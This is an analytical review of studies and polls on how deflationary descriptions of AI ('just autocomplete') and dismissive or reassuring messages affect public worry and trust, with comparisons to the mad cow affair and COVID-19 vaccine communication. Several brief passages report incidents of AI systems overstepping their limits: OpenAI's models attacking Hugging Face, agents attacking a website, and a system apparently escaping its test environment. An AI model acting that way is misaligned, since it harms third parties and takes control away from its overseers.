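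*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on AI. In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted just under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One explained language models as machines, focusing on how they generate text. Another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

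The companion video raised the ratings to an average of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference. One likely reason is that ratings were already low. People who had not seen the companion video gave language models an average of only 1.62 for emotional capacities, a group that included free will and self-awareness. Most of them didn't think a chatbot was a creature, so telling them that it isn't one would only repeat what they already believed.

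The videos did affect other answers:

- People who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw nothing, by 4.98 to 4.48.
- Those who saw the tool video trusted the models' outputs more than those who saw the companion video, by 4.77 to 4.31. The no-video group fell in between, so there is no good evidence that calling AI a tool raised trust above saying nothing.
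- Both videos made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

The half-point rise in good feeling is the closest result here to reassurance. But the machine video spent several minutes explaining how a model works, far more explanation than a spokesman gives by saying "it's just autocomplete". Some of the rise may also have come from learning anything about the subject. Chen and colleagues did not measure worry or choose people because they were worried. Their single question about trust concerned what the models produce, and participants did not rate the narrator. The evidence on reassurance is therefore indirect, and the study did not test whether a deflationary description makes people trust the person who gives it.

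A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, suggests a different use for describing chatbots as machines. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer said that visitors could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned. People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had seen the machine video agreed with its self-contradictory answers only 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. So thinking of a chatbot as a machine may make people a little more careful with it. That is a good reason to explain how chatbots work, though encouraging caution is nearly the opposite of reassuring people.

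*From tools to thieves* used software to score the metaphors people chose for AI on warmth and competence. "Search engine" scored as competent but rather cold. People whose metaphors were warmer or more competent trusted AI more. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. If the same pattern held for descriptions people hear from others, "just a search engine" might raise trust by making AI seem competent and lower it by making AI seem cold, so the overall effect would be hard to predict.

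That condition is very uncertain because the study compared different people and did not change anyone's metaphor. People who already trusted AI may have picked nicer comparisons. The study measured trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not worry or trust in companies. It also found that deflationary comparisons to search engines and computers became less common between May 2023 and August 2024, while comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common.

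### Is worry a lack of knowledge?

People who answer a worry about AI by explaining that it is simple usually assume that the worried person doesn't know how it works. Science communication researchers call this the deficit model. Edesess states the assumption openly when he writes that AI doomers "seem not to understand how LLMs work". But many of them build these systems, and Edesess himself adds that they could surely explain how LLMs work if asked, which weakens his claim.

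The public is a fairer test, since most people do not know much about AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran a survey experiment in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel. Half read three short paragraphs about AI, covering the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and romance with chatbots such as Replika. The other half read about non-AI scientific advances in the same areas, such as the finding that babies learn language through rhythm. After each paragraph, people rated how much they trusted the advance, how well they understood it, how much it would benefit humanity, and how afraid and excited it made them.

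People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas. The gap was about 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, so 0.23 is a small gap and 1.22 a very large one.)

Differences in understanding account for only a small part of the distrust, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from ignorance. Dividing the researchers' estimates gives a share of about 7% for language, 1% for medicine and 10% for dating. Fear accounted for about 16% of the gap in language, the area that included the GPT models. The gap also didn't depend on how much people said they already knew, but there were few experts to compare, since three-quarters of those who read about AI had rated their knowledge in the lowest two of five levels.

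These results count against the deficit model, but not decisively. People rated their own understanding, and someone can feel they understand a paragraph without understanding the technology. The researchers also didn't randomly assign understanding or fear, so the percentages show a correlation and don't prove a cause. Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show whether learning about AI raises or lowers trust, because everyone read a paragraph and there was no comparison group that didn't. The paragraphs also differed in other ways. In the dating area, one group read about falling in love with a chatbot and the other about brain chemistry, and people can dislike the first idea without distrusting AI in general. Nikolova and Angrisani measured fear along with trust, which few studies do, but they measured fear of the advance people had just read about and didn't test any response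 to it.

There is also an older way to approach the question, which is to ask people who aren't worried why not. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities showed Americans the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and others had signed. Its report, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, covers the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed. ("CAIS" is the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement.)

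| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Only 5% of those who disagreed, or about 17 people, said that AI was incapable of harm, usually because it had no feelings or was not intelligent enough. A few others similarly said that a program can do only what people program it to do. But seeing AI as just a program played a small part in why these people were calm. About half thought that something else was more urgent, often climate change, or that the danger was some way off.

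The wording of the statement probably raised the first figure, because it prompted people to compare AI with nuclear war, and several objected to the comparison. People may also have written down only the first reason that came to mind. A reason that keeps one person calm may not calm someone who is already frightened. Still, if "it's just autocomplete" were a powerful reassurance, more of the unworried would probably have mentioned it.

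### When AI does more than the description allows

Some of the reasons people gave in 2023 for thinking AI was not yet a threat were sensible observations about the products they had. One person said that AI might become a threat in a few years, but that "currently it's just taking information and rewriting it". Another pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably. Someone who says "currently" can easily change her mind when the products change. But a spokesman who says that AI is just autocomplete, without limiting the claim to current products, would have to contradict himself to do the same.

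His company's own marketing may not help him. In a clip from WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, says the suggestions in its new search bar go "beyond autocomplete". She was referring to the feature that finishes a query as you type, so she wasn't contradicting people who use the word to play down AI. But the public hears both messages, and companies have a strong incentive to tell customers that their AI is remarkable while telling worried people that it is ordinary.

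Speakers who play down what AI can do will probably lose some trust as more people watch agents book, buy, send and delete things. Someone who has been told that AI is a search engine, and then reads that AI agents attacked a website, could conclude that AI has changed since, that the speaker didn't know what he was talking about, or that he knew and chose to soothe her. In the last two cases, she may doubt his next reassurance even if it is true. This is an inference, because none of these studies gave people a description that played down AI, showed them AI doing something that didn't fit it, and then measured their trust in the speaker. Focus groups that heard about a real AI incident come somewhat closer.

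The closest experimental evidence, however, suggests that working with a chatbot's answers can lower people's opinion of what AI models can do. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, some people rated the models' mental capacities before working with Theta's answers and others rated them afterwards. Among those who had seen the tool video, people who had already used the answers gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and knowing things (4.79 compared with 5.33). The drop after the companion video was similar. Theta was wrong half the time, and people presumably noticed. Someone whose chatbot makes mistakes every day may therefore still believe that it is "just autocomplete". Speakers who make this claim risk more credibility with people who use capable agents or follow the news about them.

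## How do people respond to dismissive and reassuring messages about AI?

Nobody appears to have tested directly how dismissing people's worries about AI affects their trust. Searches of the web and recent research papers found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly gave worried people either a dismissive or a respectful reply and then measured their trust. Researchers have produced indirect evidence by testing optimistic quotations, cheerful articles and candidates who want fewer rules on AI. They mostly measured agreement or policy support, and hardly ever asked whether people trusted the speaker.

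The closest experiment on trust varied companies' behavior rather than their messages. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies, and treated the grades as a measure of trust. Each company's description covered five features, each with three versions. For one feature, the company either saw how its technology would benefit society and used customers' feedback, saw the benefits but ignored the feedback, or did neither. Each person graded 40 companies, and the researchers excluded the first 13 grades as practice.

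Companies that used feedback scored about 0.8 points higher than those that saw the benefits but ignored feedback. Companies that fully explained how their technology worked scored 1.8 points higher than those that explained nothing, and those that explained it selectively scored 0.9 points higher. These differences are large, since a company with the worst version of every feature would score only about 2.9. The technology's performance made almost no difference to the score.

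The results suggest that a spokesman who says "Oh, come on, it's a chatbot" would lose trust, because he has ignored feedback and explained nothing. But the participants only read about a company ignoring its customers and were not ignored themselves, and the researchers did not choose them for being worried. After reading several dozen nearly identical lists, they could also probably guess that listening was supposed to be good. Nikolova and Angrisani measured trust too, but in AI advances rather than in anyone talking about them.

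### Quotations without names

Two American surveys measured how far people agreed with statements by well-known figures, without telling them who had made the statements. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, with extra respondents in six states, and showed the quotations in random order. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) reports a poll of 1,604 adults, conducted from 29 May to 1 June, which used five statements that the pollsters had lightly edited.

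| Speaker | Statement, in brief | Asked of | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | Adults | 83% |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot imagine today | Adults | 65% |
| Pope Leo XIV | We can embrace AI to relieve suffering if we keep our capacity for relationship and love | Adults | 61% |
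| Pope Leo XIV | The builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | Voters | 60% |
| Sam Altman | AI will change jobs as new technologies always have | Adults | 54% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | Voters | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science | Voters | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | Voters | 35% |
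| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, and is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | Voters | 32% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | Adults | 22% |

The figures for voters come from Toscano and Stone, and those for adults come from YouGov. Comparing the two surveys is risky because many of Toscano and Stone's respondents took no side. 31% disagreed with Andreessen and 37% neither agreed nor disagreed, while 21% disagreed with Sacks and 44% took no side.

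Andreessen's statement is the only one in the table that tells people not to be afraid, and it did worse than any other statement Toscano and Stone tested. They call it "plausibly a 'net disagree' statement", although in their figures slightly more people agreed than disagreed. The statement also makes several claims at once. Someone who thinks AI is completely safe might still disagree that building it is a moral obligation, or that it ranks with electricity. We therefore can't tell how many of the 31% who disagreed were objecting to the claim that AI is "far from a risk that we should fear".

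Sacks's quotation is even weaker evidence about dismissal, because it is about competition and building permits and doesn't mention danger. Someone who is frightened of AI might still want her own country to build it first. The Pope's 60% is also hard to interpret, because few people would oppose moral discernment, whatever they think about the risks.

In the poll, 54% of Americans agreed with Altman's statement about jobs, so most accept at least one reassuring idea about AI. Like the deflationary descriptions of chatbots, the statement compares AI to something familiar, but it is about AI's effects and has some historical support. People can agree with it without feeling reassured. Earlier technologies put many people out of work, so a pessimist can agree too. In addition, 65% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have held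 both views.

Half of YouGov's respondents disagreed with Yudkowsky, but that doesn't mean that half the country would welcome hearing that the danger is a hoax. His statement says that everyone *will* die. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten should disagree with him, and may still lie awake over it. Softer wording gets very different answers:

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken almost the same week, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.
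- In June, 84% of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should see to it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).
- By the end of September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Timing may explain part of the difference. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month as the Quinnipiac poll, suggests that YouGov's statement test from the start of June may already be somewhat out of date.

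Leaving out speakers' names has the advantage that people judge the statement rather than the speaker. YouGov found that Americans who like the Pope and Americans who dislike him agreed with his statements at similar rates. But in real life people usually know who is speaking, and they often adopt the views of a leader they support, which political scientists call following an elite cue. Responses to "AI taking over the world is a hoax" would probably be much more partisan if the statement were attributed to Trump. Neither survey can show how large that difference would be, or how the statement would affect trust in Trump.

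### Candidates and rules

Toscano and Stone showed all respondents the same quotations, so that part of their survey was not strictly an experiment. A separate test used random assignment. Each respondent considered one Democratic or Republican candidate for the 2026 elections who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

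Voters in both parties favoured candidates who wanted companies to be liable. Supporting limits on state AI laws, known as preemption, hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Trump voters. It did not hurt them elsewhere, and in the most Democratic states Republican voters preferred Republican candidates who supported it.

Participants were randomly assigned a candidate to read about, so the differences between the positions are real effects of what people read. The size of any effect on voting is much less certain. Toscano and Stone say readers should take reports about vote-shifting "with a grain of salt", and Graham and Coppock's work on attitude change gives a good reason for that caution. When people are asked whether a position makes them more likely to vote for a candidate, they may only be saying whether they like the position.

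The institute also has a stake in the answer, since it had publicly warned against preemption several times before the survey. Toscano and Stone tried to word their questions neutrally, and some respondents accused them of favouring the AI industry. Their claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" still goes further than their results, because they tested only two such positions and one of them won among Republicans in Democratic states.

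None of the candidates dismissed people's worries about AI. A politician can support preemption because she fears AI and thinks fifty sets of state rules would be useless against it. The test therefore measured how a policy position affects stated voting intentions, and is only weak, indirect evidence about dismissive messages.

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should focus on safety review or on the opportunities of AI, and 69% chose safety review while 19% chose opportunities. The widest margin was on regulation, where 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. But the wording favored the standards, which would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The other option made users solely responsible for illegal activity and offered no benefit in return.

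In the same poll, 57% wanted to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety and security rules. So an offer of safeguards swayed a fair number of people who had looked like firm opponents. The safeguards included job protections such as retraining, which may have won some of them over. The poll measured policy preferences, and people can want rules because they don't trust the company that has to follow them.

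### What good news does

Companies often respond to worries about AI by talking about its benefits. This leaves the worries unanswered, though it isn't dismissive in itself. Researchers have tested this response more thoroughly than dismissal.

An early experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, compared a hopeful message about social progress with a frightening one about opening Pandora's box. The messages had small effects. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the hopeful message, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither, so the hopeful message barely raised support. Pictures, including those of menacing robots from films, made no difference.

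Each of those messages was a single sentence. In May 2024, other researchers ran a survey experiment with 3,165 Americans using mock news articles of about 400 words. One article described how AI could benefit health care, jobs, public safety and education, and another described what could go wrong in the same areas. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The figures below are changes on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

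| What the researchers measured | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to have good effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Wanting scientists to understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The good news made people more hopeful, but it did not make them want fewer safeguards. The bad news had about two to three times as much effect on hope and support as the good news. Nobody read both articles, so the experiment can't show whether a cheerful article would undo the effect of a frightening one.

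The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people who stayed in the article groups may therefore have been more patient than the control group, and perhaps different in other ways. This affects the comparison between the two articles less, since the same rule applied to both.

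To measure trust in science, the researchers also asked whether science overcomes problems or replaces old ones with new ones. The risk article lowered the answers by 0.22 points. But the question measures something closer to optimism than to trust, because someone can think science creates new problems and still rely on what scientists say. The experiment mainly measured beliefs about AI and support for policies, and the articles had no speaker for readers to trust or distrust.

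Optimism did much worse in focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. They didn't believe a "techno-optimistic" script's claims that AI would bring longer lives, more food and a booming economy, solve the problem of its own energy use, and be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

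The results may differ from those of the mock articles because the scripts promised more. An article saying that AI could help doctors make more accurate diagnoses is fairly easy to believe, but claims that Engagious itself describes as "miraculous" are not. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules and calls the optimistic script the "opposition", so someone who believed in that script might have written a more convincing one.

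### From executives' warnings to a real attack

Engagious also tested a script in favour of safety rules and changed it between the two rounds. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After more details came out about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack for the August groups.

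Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. People compared the attack to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They apparently meant that the stories had come true, although in other contexts people use those comparisons to dismiss the fear.

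The focus groups aren't enough to show that a real incident persuades people and a worried executive doesn't, because the incident wasn't the only thing that changed. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. In the new script, Engagious admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made listeners more willing to hear about them. The second round also took place weeks later, presumably with different people. Any of these changes could have produced some of the improvement.

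Small numbers make this worse. Suppose ten people hear each script, and four find the first convincing while seven find the second convincing. A gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the scripts were equally good. One horrified woman can also make a whole table more worried. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to randomly assign many people to versions of the script that differ only in that passage.

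The focus groups suggest that a listener horrified by the attack is unlikely to find "it's just autocomplete" very comforting. But Engagious did not give anyone that description first, so the sessions can't show whether people would blame a speaker who had used it. Engagious recorded reactions to a script and opinions about policy, but did not measure trust.

People may want rules for AI even if they don't fear catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If this is true of people generally, talking them out of their fear of extinction would do little to reduce support for regulation.

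### Counterarguments

An older and much less formal test looked at how people respond to reasons not to worry. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read an argument that AI was dangerous, said how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

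In the first poll, the arguments seemed to backfire. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates said the argument was fairly compelling. The researchers eventually noticed that they had printed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed these for the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

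If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 tries, so chance is not a very good explanation. But AI Impacts compared different polls and did not randomly assign the counterarguments, and the answers were extremely noisy. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The pollsters also included a fake argument whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones.

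The result suggests that reasons can reassure people. A counterargument differs from a dismissive message because it answers the case for worrying. The polls didn't test a dismissive message, such as "that's science fiction" with no reason given, so they can't show whether reasons calm people better than scorn does. They measured people's estimates of the chance of disaster, which are related to worry but distinct from it, and they did not measure trust.

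The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. This fits with the Engagious focus groups, where conservatives may have ignored Musk, Altman and Amodei because they suspected their motives. Another possible explanation, which one reader of the poll results pointed out, is that the experts sounded calmer than the public. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the median respondent had started at 11%.

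People don't always become less worried about AI after hearing both sides. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of the people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

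The participants had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of the world, and there was no comparison group of people who did not attend. The event also centred on a book that argues for one side. The results for newcomers and experts are more useful than the average because they suggest that the same discussion can alarm one person and slightly reassure another. A company that tests its reassuring message on its own engineers could easily misjudge how the public will respond.

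### Does talk of extinction distract people?

"This distracts from real problems" is the only form of dismissal whose factual claim researchers have tested in large experiments. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading headlines about extinction distracted people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick a convenient question afterwards. They tested 69 hypotheses across three experiments and corrected for the likelihood that a few would look true by chance.

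The correction matters most for the one result that suggested distraction, a 0.42-point fall in people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. In the third experiment, those ratings rose by 0.11 points. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in the third experiment between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

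Some results point the opposite way. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction. Reading about one danger of AI may make people more likely to believe in others.

The experiments can't easily detect distraction, because asking people about a harm such as biased algorithms makes them think about it. A distracted person may rate the harm as highly as ever when asked, yet never bring it up herself or read an article about it. Five headlines are also very little compared with years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable people thought AI was of causing each harm, how likely they thought the harm was, and how serious it would be. These questions measure a form of worry, not attention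 or trust.

The experiments did not cover distraction in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented social and environmental harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies use talk of extinction to distract from other harms. They think OpenAI's agreements suggest the company is trying to restrict discussion of all harms, and they note that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

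Gilardi drew a conciliatory conclusion from the experiments. He told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Hoes was less careful when she announced the paper on social media. She wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", the kind of label that people worried about extinction resent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is one of them, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. But he accepted the result, and even thought her phrase made it more believable, because it suggested that any bias she had was against the people her finding helped.

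## What happened in other fields when public worries were dismissed?

Researchers in other fields have measured how much people trust a speaker who dismisses a worry, which AI studies mostly leave out. Their evidence concerns beef, vaccines, nanotechnology and conspiracy theories, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Each experiment also tests only one feature of a dismissive message. One varies how vague a reassurance is, another how rude the speaker is, and others a single label. The mad cow affair was much messier than these experiments, with the British government spending ten years reassuring the whole country about a danger that turned out to be real.

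### "It is safe to eat beef"

In December 1986 Britain's State Veterinary Service discovered bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a new and always fatal disease that made cattle's brains spongy. The obvious worry was that people could catch it from beef. *BSE Inquiry* (Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith, 2000) lists what the government told the public for the next ten years: there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans, it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught BSE. By September 2000 there had been more than 80 cases of the variant.

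Lord Phillips, a judge, led the public inquiry that followed. He and his two colleagues heard 333 witnesses. They considered whether the government had covered up the truth and concluded that it had not lied. In the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), they found that the government believed the risk was remote, followed the advice of independent scientists and took sensible precautions, though sometimes late. But they also found that it was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", and they called its campaign of reassurance a mistake.

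At first the British government had a reason to be calm about BSE. Sheep have long suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, which doesn't seem to harm people who eat them, and the theory was that BSE would behave the same way. That theory looked weaker as research continued. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government didn't hide the research, but it never told the public of any change in how likely human infection seemed.

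Some official statements also failed to mention that beef was safe only if everyone followed the precautions the government had introduced to protect people, so the public heard that BSE couldn't infect humans at all. The government also didn't tell the people enforcing those precautions that human health might be at stake. The inquiry found that enforcement was less rigorous because BSE was widely believed to be harmless to humans. The confident reassurance may therefore have made beef somewhat more dangerous.

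Claims that an AI system is under control often have an unstated condition of the same kind. "It can't get onto the internet" means that it can't as long as its test environment contains it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's failed to. A spokesman who mentions the condition will sound less reassuring, but his statement will still be true if the test environment fails.

The BSE Inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed in March 1996, and that a significant reason was the earlier impression that BSE couldn't infect people. It also found that confidence in government statements about risk had suffered. Phillips and his colleagues reviewed 3,000 files of documents, so their judgement deserves some weight. Still, a single case can't separate the effect of the reassurance from the effect of the deaths. Families might have been just as angry if the government had warned them about BSE but failed to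 keep it out of their food.

Reassurances are also more likely to be investigated and remembered when they turn out to be wrong. The BSE inquiry lasted nearly three years, but if the disease had behaved like scrapie, ministers could have said exactly the same things and hardly anyone would remember them. The affair is therefore good evidence of how badly reassurance can fail when the danger is real, but not of how much harm it does otherwise. A British experiment on COVID-19 vaccines supports the point about failed reassurance on a small scale. When conflicting information arrived, people who had read a confident announcement lost more trust than people who had read a tentative one, by about a third of a standard deviation.

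Britain later set up a Food Standards Agency, partly to restore public confidence. In its response to the inquiry, quoted by Just Food, the agency blamed "secrecy, and the reluctance to trust the public" and promised that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". But "secrecy" doesn't quite fit what the inquiry found about communication. Much of the science was public, but people lacked a plain statement of what it meant for them. An AI company could make the same mistake by publishing a long technical report on its model's failures while its spokesman says the model is safe.

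### Vague reassurance and honest bad news

The mad cow affair combined vagueness, omission and a real disaster. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of vagueness alone in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Their preregistered experiments included more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some messages about the vaccines were vague, while others were transparent about either a vaccine's good features or its bad ones.

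Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague, reassuring messages didn't increase acceptance, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Bad news about side effects puts some people off, but in these experiments, soothing, vague messages didn't persuade those people either. Officials who hesitate to mention side effects tend to assume that such messages will work, and usually think they are choosing between honesty and persuasion. Whether openness puts people off also depends on what there is to disclose. When researchers gave British adults detailed information about COVID-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, it had no significant effect on their worries about side effects or their intention to get vaccinated.

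Petersen thinks openness is worthwhile even if fewer people accept a vaccine at first. He told Medical Xpress (2021) that trust in the health authorities is the most crucial factor in securing support for vaccines, and that openness protects this trust for the next round of vaccination or the next health crisis. For openness to increase the total number of doses, it must add more later doses than it loses at first. As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 people, 600 accept a first dose after an open message and 650 after one that hides the drawbacks. If 580 of the first group and 520 of the second return for a booster, openness leads to 1,180 doses and concealment to 1,170. If the difference in boosters were only 40, concealment would lead to more doses. The experiments measured reactions to messages, not what people did a year later, so the long-term benefit is a reasonable prediction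 and not a finding.

The trade-off between acceptance and trust looks different for AI. Health authorities have a good reason to want people to accept a vaccine, because it protects those who take it and often those around them. Nobody needs a chatbot in the same way. If a company described its model's failures frankly, and fewer people used the model but more trusted the company, the public would lose little, though the company would lose sales. The vaccine experiments therefore give the public a stronger reason to demand openness from AI companies than they give the companies to offer it.

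*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans, who are more like people worried about AI than the representative samples Petersen and colleagues studied. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, while about 12% had become more open-minded and the rest hadn't changed. Of those who had become more sceptical, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand and 61% felt that key information was missing, for instance about harms and uncertainties.

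These are people's own accounts of why they changed, and some of them may have distrusted vaccines all along. The same Germans ranked sample messages by how trustworthy they seemed, and the fully transparent message did not clearly rank first. Perhaps they cared less about transparency than their complaints suggest, or perhaps a message has little effect once someone has stopped trusting the sender.

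### When a firm answer is the better one

A speaker can be trustworthy without sounding unsure about everything. The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* describes research on messages that treated vaccines as a matter of uncertainty. People who saw them thought vaccines were riskier, were less inclined to get vaccinated, and had less trust in the CDC, America's national public health agency. They also became more likely to endorse strategies of science denial.

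Petersen and colleagues, by contrast, found that bad news raised trust. The results likely differ because the two kinds of message gave people different information. A transparent message about drawbacks gives readers facts they can use, such as how a vaccine may affect them, while one that merely casts doubt worries them without giving them any facts to weigh. If the evidence on a particular fear is overwhelming, a firm answer is accurate, and an official who hedges to seem humble will mislead people. Officials can be firm without being dismissive if they give their reasons.

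Expert backing doesn't always help. *Experimental pre-tests of public health communications on the COVID-19 vaccine* (2022), from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, describes a randomised test of several ways to promote vaccination. It reports no detectable effect from medical endorsement, or from messages about risk and altruism. Many participants had presumably already heard that doctors recommended the vaccine. Evidence that experts agree can only change the minds of people who didn't know it, or who trust the experts more than they trust the person who first alarmed them.

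In a British trial from April 2021, people with neutral or negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine seemed to find a balanced message about it slightly more trustworthy than a persuasive one, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

### "A series of really dumb methodological mistakes"

The vaccine messages were all polite. König and Jucks (2019) tested the effect of rudeness alone. People judged a science communicator who used either neutral or aggressive language in a debate about health. For example, the neutral version accused someone of "a series of methodological mistakes", while the aggressive version called them "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". People rated the neutral speaker as more trustworthy and his information as more credible.

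Both versions contain the same criticism, so the insult adds nothing to the argument, and it makes the speaker less believable. The result suggests that people will be more likely to believe an AI company's spokesman who says "your test was badly designed" than one who says "only a doomer would design a test like that", even if they have no stake in the matter.

But the participants were onlookers, and nobody was rude to them. The woman at the public meeting might take an insult much harder than someone watching. Her friends in the room might resent it too, while the spokesman's admirers might enjoy it.

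*The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014) found that onlookers can react in opposite ways to rude comments. The study was about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the smallest scales, which most Americans knew little about. A representative sample of 2,338 Americans read a balanced newspaper blog post followed by comments that varied in civility (UW-Madison, 2013). Name-calling made some people think nanotechnology was riskier and others think it was safer, depending on how they had felt about it beforehand and how religious they were.

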